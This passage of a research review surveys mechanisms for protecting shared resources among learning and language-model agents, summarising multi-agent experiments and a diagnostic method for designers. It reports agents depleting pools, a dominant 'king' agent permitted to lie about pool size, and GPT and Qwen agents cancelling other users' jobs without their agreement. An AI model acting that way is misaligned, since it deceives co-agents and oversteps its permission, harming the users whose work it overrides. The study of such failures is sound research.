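The planner and the harvesters adapted to each other throughout training, and Danassis and colleagues measured the results at the end. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same pricing policy would protect the stocks from new harvesters, or from harvesters that learn differently.

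### Fines found by search

Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, avoided the timing problem by letting the agents finish learning before judging each set of fines. This was affordable because their game was very simple. In each round, four agents each take between 0 and 5 units. If $h_i$ is what agent $i$ takes and $\bar h$ is the group average, the agent earns

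$$h_i - 0.8\,\bar h - 0.05\,\bar h^2.$$

If everyone takes 2, each earns 0.2. A selfish agent should always take 5, but if every agent does, each loses 0.25. There is no stock to run down, so the damage appears at once.

The agents kept an average of what each amount had earned them and experimented less over time. They also assumed that similar amounts have similar results, so a poor result from 4 lowered their estimates for 3 and 5.

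The planner set a separate fine, from 0 to 10, for each amount an agent could take. It started with random fines, simulated how a group would learn to respond, tried slightly different fines and kept the best. It repeated this search from 25 starting points. Zosh and colleagues compared the result with the fines that game theory recommends for rational players who occasionally make random mistakes:

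| Units taken | Fine from theory | Fine from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 10 |

The fines found by the search recovered about 91% of the welfare that selfish behaviour would have lost, while the theoretical fines recovered 15% with the same agents.

Zosh and colleagues explain that learners keep experimenting with whatever seems to raise their reward, so larger fines are needed to discourage harmful experiments. But a simpler reason the theoretical fines did so badly is that they exactly cancel the gain from overuse. If the other three agents take 2, an agent earns 0.2 whether it takes 2, 3, 4 or 5. Taking 2 is therefore as rational as taking more, but a learner has no reason to prefer it. Slightly higher fines might have closed much of the gap, so the comparison shows the danger of setting fines with no margin more clearly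 than the advantage of searching for them.

The best fines also depended on how the agents learned and whether the fines were returned to the group. When Zosh and colleagues removed the agents' assumption that similar amounts have similar results, the search found a fine of only 2.42 for taking 5, which recovered about the same share of welfare. When the simulation returned the fines to the group, heavy fines no longer reduced total welfare, and the search produced fines of about 10 for taking 4 or 5. The fine for taking 3 was only 0.8, because a heavier one would have discouraged agents from taking 2 as well.

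In a further version, two parties proposed fines, and the agents voted after simulating how each proposal would affect them. The winning fines recovered 81% of the lost welfare. They included a pointless fine of 2.7 for taking 1 unit, which is less than the ideal amount. The losing party changed its proposal after each election while the winner kept its own, so a flawed proposal could keep winning as long as the alternative was worse.

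### A shared pool tested on people

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on simulated players that imitated people, then tested it on real people. In the game, four players share a pool that starts with 200 flowers. In each round, the planner decides how many flowers to give each player, and each player decides how many to return. The number of flowers returned grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. Players are paid for what they keep. The game ends after 40 rounds, or earlier if the pool runs out. Players don't know the number of rounds.

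If the planner hands out the whole pool equally, each player gets 50 flowers. If each player then returns 36 and keeps 14, the pool refills completely, because $4 \times 36 \times 1.4$ is just over 200. But a player who keeps all 50 still gets a quarter of whatever is in the pool next round.

The mechanism could instead divide the flowers in proportion to what each player last returned. This rewards generosity, but a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round. That player then has nothing to return, so they get nothing in any later round either.

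Koster and colleagues collected several hundred games in which people played under various mixtures of these two rules. They trained neural networks to imitate the players, then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on these simulated players. The planner was trained to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. It had a memory of earlier rounds, so it could respond to a player's history.

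They then recruited 640 people in groups of four, with 40 groups for each way of dividing the pool:

- With equal division, only 5% of groups kept the pool going to the end.
- With an even mixture of the two rules, 30% did.
- With proportional division, 60% did, but never with all four players still receiving flowers.
- With the trained planner, 65% did, and in more than half of those groups all four players were still receiving flowers.

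The planner's groups also kept about 150% more flowers than the groups with proportional division, the best of the three fixed rules. Inequality was lower, with a Gini coefficient just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. Equality was not part of the planner's objective, but players who still receive flowers can help refill the pool.

The planner usually stopped giving flowers to players who returned nothing, but after about one to five rounds it brought them back with a generous offer. It divided flowers more equally when the pool was full and favoured the most generous players when the pool was low.

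This is stronger evidence than a test on the agents used in training, because the planner had never interacted with people before. It worked because the imitations were accurate. They even predicted how people would respond to a rule that had not been part of their training. However, all the participants came from the UK and the USA. The game also gives the planner unusual power, because it decides how much each player receives, whereas fishers in an open lake decide for themselves how much to take.

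### A rule that players could understand

Koster and colleagues used what they had learned about the planner to write a much simpler rule. It divides a share $w$ of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, with

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22},$$

where $R$ is the number of flowers in the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 flowers, the rule divides about a third of the pool equally, and at 150 less than 1%. The high exponent matters because players who have dropped out need a large enough share to start contributing again. If the rule brought them back while the pool was low, they would get too little to take part properly.

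In a second experiment with new groups, people kept about as much under this rule as under the trained planner, and more than under proportional division. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on imitations of the people who had played since the first planner was trained, and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. People kept more in total under the new planner, but the simple rule again produced less inequality.

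Players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. But the instructions had explained how the simple rule worked, while players with the trained planner were told only that it aimed to help everyone earn as much as possible. The ratings may partly reflect that difference. Being easy to explain is still an advantage of a rule with one formula, since nobody could have explained the neural network to players as clearly.

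A final experiment tested whether the new planner's benefit would fade as people got used to it. Groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third with the planner, and fell with proportional division.

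## Do mechanisms protect a commons shared by language-model agents?

Some mechanisms help language-model agents share a resource, particularly contracts and leaders with no stake of their own. Mechanisms have a much weaker record when the resource can't meet everyone's needs. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a text description of the situation and writes the decision. Mechanisms fail more often because these agents misread the rule, don't look far enough ahead, follow instructions that conflict with it or distrust one another. Lack of training is rarely the cause, since the agents usually don't learn from rewards during the game.

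Language-model agents read rules as text, which also affects whether a hidden mechanism can work. A reinforcement learner can learn to avoid a constant charge that it can't observe. A language-model agent can respond to a charge in the first round if its instructions describe it. If the text never mentions the charge, the agent will behave as before unless it infers from its earnings that something has changed.

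### A fishery managed by discussion

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, which several later experiments extend. Its fishery follows the rules of the earlier lake example, with five agents and up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, the program reveals everyone's catch, and the agents discuss it before the remaining fish double. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. In two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river.

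The discussion works as a mechanism because agents can agree on a limit, though nothing enforces it. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of its runs. The rate was 47% for Claude-3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 7% for GPT-4. The other eight models in the main results, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Sonnet, never sustained the resource for the full year, and with most of them it collapsed almost immediately.

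When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion, the four best models overused the resource 22% more. Ostrom's human subjects also did better when they could talk, even when they couldn't enforce promises. But GPT-4o's agreements were fragile. In one test, four agents had three months to agree on a limit before a newcomer joined, instructed to care only about its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

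Poor foresight seems to explain many of the collapses. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also lasted longer in the game.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and harvested 29 more units. Piatti and colleagues credit "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, which the program had calculated. Some of the improvement may have come from having that number, and a test that supplied only the number would help separate its effect from that of universalization.

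These scores are dated because all the models are from 2024 or earlier. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models on a version of the fishery, with discussion but no binding rules. Across these models, the lake and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Rehm used only the fishery, the easiest of the three original scenarios, and required each agent to catch a minimum amount to survive.

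### A reserve that agents drained when supplies were short

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) shows more precisely when recent models overuse a resource that no mechanism protects. The experiment tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in groups of four copies of the same model. Each agent managed the electricity for a household that needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night. The household's daytime surplus covered 7.25 kWh, and the household could draw the other 2.75 kWh from a shared reserve. The reserve partly refilled each day, fastest when it was half full.

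The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had drawn. Each was told to keep its own household supplied throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

Together, the four households wanted 11 kWh a night from the reserve. When the reserve could renew at least that much, all three models kept it healthy. When it could renew at most 9.17 kWh, the agents had practically emptied it by the end of 29 out of 30 runs. In this condition, more than nine-tenths of the electricity they had to take from the outside grid came in the second half of the run.

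Avoiding this would have taken little restraint. The gap between 11 and 9.17 is less than half a kWh per household, or about 5% of its nightly demand, and agents could switch off some of that demand.

The researchers also calculated how selfish households would behave if they planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, these households would preserve the reserve, but at 0.90 they would run it down about as far as the models had. *Draining the Energy Commons* therefore describes the models as behaving like impatient planners. The calculation considers only simple fixed policies in a game that never ends, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models were impatient or failed to understand how the reserve renews itself. Asking the models to reason more didn't reliably help. Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT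 and Grok showed no clear improvement.

### Laws that agents write themselves

In Rehm's main experiment, agents in the fishery could pass binding laws. After each harvest and discussion, an agent could propose a law written as a short computer program. A checker ran the program on a copy of the game, and the agents saw its predicted effects before they voted. If a majority approved, the law stayed in force for later rounds. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel an agent.

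Each of the five agents needed seven fish a round. An agent that caught fewer had to use its savings, and left the game for good if these ran out. Rehm compared three lakes, with 40 runs for each lake with laws and 40 without. Eight models each played an equal share of the runs: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, the Flash and 122B versions of Qwen 3.5, and Mistral's Small 4 and Large 3. The last two columns of the table show how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

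| Size of the lake | Sustainable catch by the end | What five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the lake with plenty of fish, laws raised this rate by 22.5 percentage points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the poorest lake, laws made almost no difference.

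The poorest lake could eventually feed only four agents, so the group had to build up savings, reduce its numbers or let somebody starve. Agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. Across the three lakes, they passed 35% of proposed catch limits, but only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named an agent to be expelled. Rehm identifies the vote as the bottleneck. But the voters may sometimes have had good reason to refuse. In the poorest lake, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two agents, which was more than necessary if the lake was healthy.

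Two changes each raised the success rate in the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. The first let the models reason for longer. All the groups that then succeeded did so by voting members out, which Rehm still counts as a success if nobody starved. The second gave the group a shared treasury of 100 units at the start. Most of the groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members by passing laws to share it out. This shows that agents can distribute a surplus, but the treasury also made the shortage less severe.

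Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. This agent passed fewer laws than the voting groups did, so removing the vote didn't solve the whole problem.

Rehm also tested how the presentation of a law that expelled an agent affected the vote. The law received 8% of votes when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55% when it would expel somebody only in a later round, so the preview showed no immediate effect. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so voters generally hadn't overlooked it.

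### Why contracts did better than reputation

*CoopEval* compares several mechanisms using the same models and games. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports results for six language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini with and without reasoning. On the scale below, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average score |
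|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with a longer history | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with a player's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.801 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can make an outcome an equilibrium if every player would be better off with it than in some equilibrium of the original game. But players still have to find the new equilibrium and expect the others to play it.

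Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for agents to understand than reputation. A contract specifies how payments depend on actions, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate its choice. With reputation, it has to predict another player's behaviour from their history. Uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. A longer history, which also covered a player's former partners and their partners, made results worse. The agents also had no way to agree on what a good record meant, which is the same coordination problem reinforcement learners faced.

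Contracts seem easier for language models to use than for reinforcement learners. In Harvest, PPO agents needed a special training phase before contracts worked, whereas a language model can read the terms and respond to them straight away. But CoopEval's games are much simpler than Harvest and have no stock of apples or fish to exhaust. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms. A reputation system with an agreed norm might do better.

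Details that don't change a rule can still affect how agents respond to it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, found that telling agents a cap's numerical value changed what they requested, even though the cap was otherwise identical.

Instructions about character may also help protect a commons, though possibly less dependably than changes to payoffs. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated farmers who shared a river for irrigation and a lake for fishing in Central Asia's Amu Darya basin. They told each of three language models to be rational, altruistic or balanced, and compared the effect of these instructions with that of taxes on harmful use. The instructions had less effect. However, a conventional program calculated the farmers' equilibrium strategies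 in the version with taxes, so the comparison doesn't show that language models respond better to taxes than to instructions.

### What happens in larger groups

Even if individual agents don't learn, their users can switch to whatever earns more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies that put either the group or the individual first. The model described each strategy in English and then turned it into code that played the game, so simulating hundreds of agents took little compute.

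In each of the commons game's 20 rounds, an agent could take a restrained share or twice as much. It knew how many agents had held back in the previous round but not which ones, so it couldn't single out offenders. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. After many generations, groups of four achieved 91% of the possible welfare, while groups of 64 achieved 15%.

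The game's arithmetic helps explain the difference. If everyone else holds back, one agent that takes a double share reduces the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. An overuser in the larger group can therefore double its catch now without much reducing what it can take later. Willis and colleagues point out that small groups also benefit because some, by chance, consist entirely of agents that put the group first, and these agents can earn enough for other users to copy them.

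Asking for cooperative strategies didn't always solve the problem. When every agent in a group used such a strategy, Claude's and GPT's strategies did well at every group size tested, up to 256 agents. Gemini's did well in groups of four but reached only about half the possible welfare in groups of 64.

A suitable mechanism can make the same kind of imitation favour cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues let successful models become more common in CoopEval, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 without a mechanism but rose from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts. Willis and colleagues recommend mechanisms for large populations but didn't test any, so it isn't clear whether a commons with 64 users would see a similar gain.

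### When one agent has more power

Many mechanisms give an agent special authority, such as the power to divide a resource or enforce a limit. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) shows that this can fail badly when the powerful agent also takes from the pool. Four agents share a pool of $120. In each round, they decide how much to take, and the remainder doubles, up to $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so agents have a more immediate reason for restraint than in GovSim.

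In the unequal versions, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" can take up to $30, like everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round and may lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds, in five runs per model and version:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King that can lie |
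|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1, Mistral-Large-3, Gemini-3.1-Flash and Gemma-3-27B. Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie. Gemini-3.1-Flash was the only model besides GPT-4o whose pool always survived under a king.

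A king that empties the pool usually earns less overall. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes it all, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it earns $5 from that plus $15 from its share of the remainder, and the pool recovers. At $20 a round, it would earn $240 over 12 rounds.

On separate questions about this kind of trade-off, the six models in the table chose sustainable use over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also picked a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left. Borah found that pools lasted longer when the dominant agent took less, but this is partly built into the game. The difference between the models' test answers and their behaviour in the game is more revealing, because it shows that a model can identify the better policy and still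 not follow it.

### A separate agent for every user

In practice, agents that share a resource may work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. The models were Qwen3.8-max, two versions of Claude (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), though not every test included all five.

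The test closest to a commons involved 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Unlike fish, the tokens didn't regrow, and there were too few to finish every job. The researchers' agents could message one another, but each initially knew only its own user's priorities. With Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% for a coordinator. With Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and a coordinator 32%. Without messages, the teams' scores dropped to 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

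Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. These problems differ from overuse, and a tax on token use might not solve them.

The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this less than once per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, though the users who lost their jobs might have been worse off. Similarly, removing rivals from the game helped protect the apples in Harvest.

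Adding a leader helped the Claude teams at every size. Paliskara and colleagues gave this extra agent no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the total value of completed work. When they also told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator. Borah's kings, by contrast, competed for the resource they controlled. The experiments differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a leader's stake in the resource matters as much as its authority.

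Teams don't always need a leader, either. In another test, four agents had to get software changes checked and approved before a deadline, using one or two shared machines. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the value of the best plan without a leader and 92% with one. The leaderless teams mainly lacked a common ranking of the changes. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, teams reached roughly 97% with or without a leader.

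### Which failures are new?

Several of the failures also occur among reinforcement learners. Overuse spreads when it earns more than restraint, whether agents learn from their own rewards or users copy one another's agents. In both cases, agents struggle to use reputation when they can't count on others to reward a good record.

Language-model agents, like reinforcement learners, can lack information they need, although they can miss it in a different way. Paliskara and colleagues tested groups of agents that placed a shared food order or booked a trip. One user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent this request to the agent that finalised the order or booking. But the message was in that agent's input before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the other cases, the agent couldn't act on the request,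 just as a reinforcement learner can't act on a reputation score it can't see.

Language models also fail in some ways that have no real equivalent in reinforcement learners. A language model can answer a question about sustainable use correctly and then deplete the pool when it plays. Its choices can also change with the wording, even when the consequences stay the same. In a further test of the poorest lake, Rehm asked agents to vote on their own expulsion. When the agents saw a note about duty to the community, 91% of votes were in favour, compared with 2.5% when the note was about self-interest. A designer who tested only one wording could easily mistake its effect for the effect of the law.

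A rule depends less on its wording when software enforces it. For the shared orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues first gave Claude teams written rules against finalising too early and overriding other agents' changes. The teams did better, but still much worse than the coordinator. The researchers then reran failed cases with software that prevented an agent from finalising anything until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the special request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the software change. For Sonnet 5 teams, the rates were 62% and 30%.

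## How can a designer find out why a mechanism had no effect?

A designer can find out why a mechanism had no effect by testing each possible cause separately. The harvest alone doesn't reveal the cause, because it can stay the same whether a penalty is too small, a score is impossible to interpret or agents never discover a response that would pay. Researchers have developed suitable tests for various purposes, and a designer could run them in this order:

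| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Does an agent earn more by complying? | The incentive is too weak |
| Can a single agent learn to comply when the others are fixed and already enforce the rule? | The agent can't observe what it needs, or its learning method can't find the response |
| Do agents act differently when the signal changes? | They aren't using the information |
| Do agents still comply when they all learn together? | The group can't establish or maintain enforcement |

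The order matters because early results affect how to interpret later ones. For example, if complying doesn't increase an agent's reward, the agent hasn't made a mistake by not learning to comply.

### Does compliance pay?

The designer can write two policies by hand, one compliant and one greedy, and see which earns more. Neither policy needs training, so hundreds of episodes take little computing time. Which one earns more may depend on what the other agents do, so the designer should try every mixture of the two policies across the agents.

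A Schelling diagram displays the results. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines the diagram as two curves. When $\ell$ of the other agents cooperate, one curve gives the average return of an agent that also cooperates, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the other gives the return of an agent that defects, $R_d(\ell)$.

Suppose five agents share an orchard. A greedy agent collects 60 apples, plus 10 for each other agent that complies. A compliant agent collects 20 fewer than it would by being greedy. The designer then adds a mechanism in which each compliant agent tags every greedy agent, and each tag takes 8 apples from the agent tagged. For simplicity, tagging takes no time.

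| Other agents that comply | Compliant agent | Greedy agent without tagging | Greedy agent with tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 66 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 68 |

Without tagging, an agent always gets 20 more reward by being greedy, but with tagging it does better by complying if at least three others comply. If agents trained from scratch ignore tagging, three of them may never have complied at once, so the penalty isn't necessarily too small.

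Hughes and colleagues call the incentive to defect when most others cooperate "greed", and the incentive to defect when few others do "fear". Tagging removes greed in this example but leaves fear. If greed remains, the designer needs a larger penalty, but if only fear remains, getting more agents to comply at the start may be enough. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a related number, the minimum viable coalition size, which is the smallest number of cooperators that each earn more than they would if everyone defected. Here it is four, since four compliant agents earn 70 each, compared with 60 each when all five agents are greedy.

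A single cooperator may achieve little in such a game. Guo and colleagues put agents based on different language models together in teams. One cooperative agent could keep the river clean for the others, to its own disadvantage, but it couldn't stop the team from exhausting the orchard.

The diagram can also show how large a penalty has to be. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* includes a diagram for people playing Cleanup. Players collected about 372 apples each when everyone cooperated and 110 when everyone defected. A lone defector among cooperators collected about 466. A penalty therefore has to take more than about 93 apples from a lone defector to make cooperation the better choice.

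A good compliant policy can be hard to write for a complicated game. Hughes and colleagues instead trained the cooperators for their 2018 diagram of Harvest, using a version of the game that prevented them from gathering apples in sparse areas.

A Schelling diagram compares only two policies, and a third may beat both. In the example, complying meant holding back and tagging, but an agent might do better by holding back and leaving the tagging to others. The designer should therefore also compare agents that hold back and tag against agents that only hold back.

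The payoffs also change as agents become more skilled. Perolat and colleagues drew payoff diagrams at different stages of training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that refrained from tagging lowered everyone's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents refrained, each additional one helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. A diagram drawn early in training could therefore misstate the payoffs for experienced agents.

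### Can one agent learn the response?

If complying earns an agent more reward when enough others enforce the rule, the designer can hold the others' policies fixed and train one agent among them. This makes learning much easier because the agent's environment no longer changes as the others learn. The lone Harvest agent of Perolat and colleagues had a similar advantage, and it learned to leave apples to regrow. But nobody was enforcing a rule there, so its success doesn't show that an agent can learn to avoid sanctions.

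If the learner doesn't comply, three changes can narrow down the cause:

- **Give it a direct warning.** The designer adds an input that shows whether eating the nearest apple would lead to a sanction. If the agent now learns to comply, its original observations were inadequate.
- **Sanction it at once.** If the agent learns from immediate sanctions but not from delayed ones, it had trouble connecting its act with the consequence.
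- **Start it with the compliant policy.** If it keeps complying as training continues, it can maintain the response but had trouble finding it, probably because it explored too little.

An agent may also comply at first and then gradually stop. The designer can then check its return. If the return has risen, the agent has found a policy that earns more reward than complying, so the incentive is still inadequate. If it has fallen, the problem lies in the learning method.

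### Do the agents use the signal?

Researchers who study whether agents can develop their own language have a similar problem, because an agent may send informative messages that no other agent uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what another agent does. For a reputation score, the equivalent questions are whether the score reflects an agent's conduct and whether other agents act on it.

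Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling is easy to mistake for communication. They trained pairs of agents to exchange messages and then play a simple game whose payoffs changed every round. The messages helped predict the sender's next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages still predicted the sender's actions just as well, even though the other agent never received them. This happened because the same layers of the neural network produced both messages and actions, and the correlation almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

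A commons could produce a similar false link. Greedy agents have low scores and tend to go where the apples are, which is also where agents fire at rivals. Low scorers might therefore get tagged more often even if every agent ignored the scores.

To avoid this error, the designer has to change the score and keep everything else in the situation the same. Let $o$ be a recorded situation, $p(m)$ the frequency of score $m$, and $\pi(a \mid o, m)$ the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it sees that score. With $\bar\pi(a \mid o)$ as the average probability over all scores, the influence of the score in this situation is

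$$I(o) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o, m)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\bar\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

Lowe and colleagues average this kind of quantity over many situations and call the result the causal influence of communication. If an agent tags a neighbour with probability 0.3 when the score is low and 0.1 when it is high, and both scores are equally common, the influence is about 0.03. It would be 0 if the agent ignored the score, and 0.69 if the score completely determined whether the agent tagged the neighbour. In the experiment with messages, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and in nearly all of the largest.

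The designer should calculate the influence separately for each situation before averaging. An agent that turns towards every low scorer will turn left about half the time and right the other half. If the designer averaged the turns over all situations first, the score would seem unrelated to their direction.

There are several ways to change the signal, and they test different things:

- **Shuffle it.** The designer swaps the scores of the agents in view. The network still receives familiar numbers in plausible places, but they no longer describe the right agents.
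- **Freeze it.** Every agent keeps the same typical score. This shows whether variation in the scores matters.
- **Remove it and retrain.** This shows whether having the scores during training improves the result.

Removing the signal from already trained agents is less reliable. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are very sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so an agent may perform badly when its messages are replaced with zeros, even if the messages never contained anything useful. They recommend training agents from scratch both with and without the signal.

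An agent's response to a signal may not show that it uses the signal's content. The formal definition of positive listening requires only that some message lead to different behaviour from a blank one. An agent that reacts the same way to every score, because any score shows that somebody is there, would meet this definition without distinguishing good agents from bad ones. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) also considers positive listening a relatively weak requirement and proposes a stricter version that accounts for sensitivity.

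A signal can also help in a way the designer didn't intend. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found that part of the benefit agents got from memory came from being able to keep track of time. Reputation scores that fall steadily through an episode could also help agents keep track of time. A designer could test this by comparing the effect of swapping scores between agents at the same moment, which preserves the timing information, with that of swapping them between different moments, which destroys it.

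If agents ignore the signal, it may be redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict a player's action and found that the predictions were about as accurate without the player's message, because the payoffs already provided most of the information needed.

### Does the response last when everyone learns?

An agent that complies among fixed enforcers may stop once the enforcers start learning too. The designer can test this by training one group that starts by acting at random and another that already complies and enforces the rule. If compliance lasts in the second group but never develops in the first, agents can maintain it but can't learn it unaided. Keeping a few enforcers fixed early in training might help. If compliance fails in both groups, the designer can check what changed first. If tagging declines before overharvesting begins, that would suggest that agents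 left enforcement to others.

Learners can easily miss a good equilibrium. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could remember the previous round. The game had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so agents could benefit from rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did.

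The designer should also measure whether greedy agents are sanctioned more often than restrained ones. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* compares the chance of being zapped for agents with the free-riders' colour and agents with the dominant berry's colour. A large difference gives agents a clear reason to change. If greedy and restrained agents are equally likely to be sanctioned, more sanctions won't teach anyone restraint.

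### A follow-up to the 2021 experiment

These tests could help explain why reputation scores had so little effect in the 2021 experiment by Dougherty and colleagues, in which ten agents saw one another's scores but earned rewards only for apples. Nobody seems to have carried out this follow-up.

The designer should first test whether tagging low scorers increases an agent's reward, because restraint doesn't protect an agent from being tagged until others tag selectively. Three scripted policies would be enough: one that never tags, one that tags the closest agent, and one that tags only low scorers. If tagging the closest agent earns at least as much reward as tagging only low scorers, agents have no reason to look at the scores.

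The designer could also train a small network to predict how many apples a neighbour will take in the next 25 steps (the length of a time-out), both with and without the neighbour's score as an input. If the score doesn't improve the prediction, either the score measures greed badly or, as the team suspected, the agents are too similar for it to matter.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tagging low scorers earns no more than tagging the closest agent | Incentive |
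| It earns more, but a lone learner does it only if a simple label replaces the score | Observation |
| A lone learner doesn't do it even with the label, but continues if it starts with that policy | Learning, probably too little exploration |
| A lone learner does it with the original scores, but ten learners together do not | Learning as a group |
| All ten tag low scorers, but greedy agents still earn more than restrained ones | Incentive, because time-outs are too rare or too short |

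If the team still has the original agents, an even quicker test would be to shuffle the scores and see whether the slight drop in tagging was related to how the agents read them.

### How many runs are enough?

These tests are unreliable if the designer trains the agents only once or twice, because training depends on random choices, such as the network's initial settings and where apples regrow. A number called a seed determines these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end very differently.

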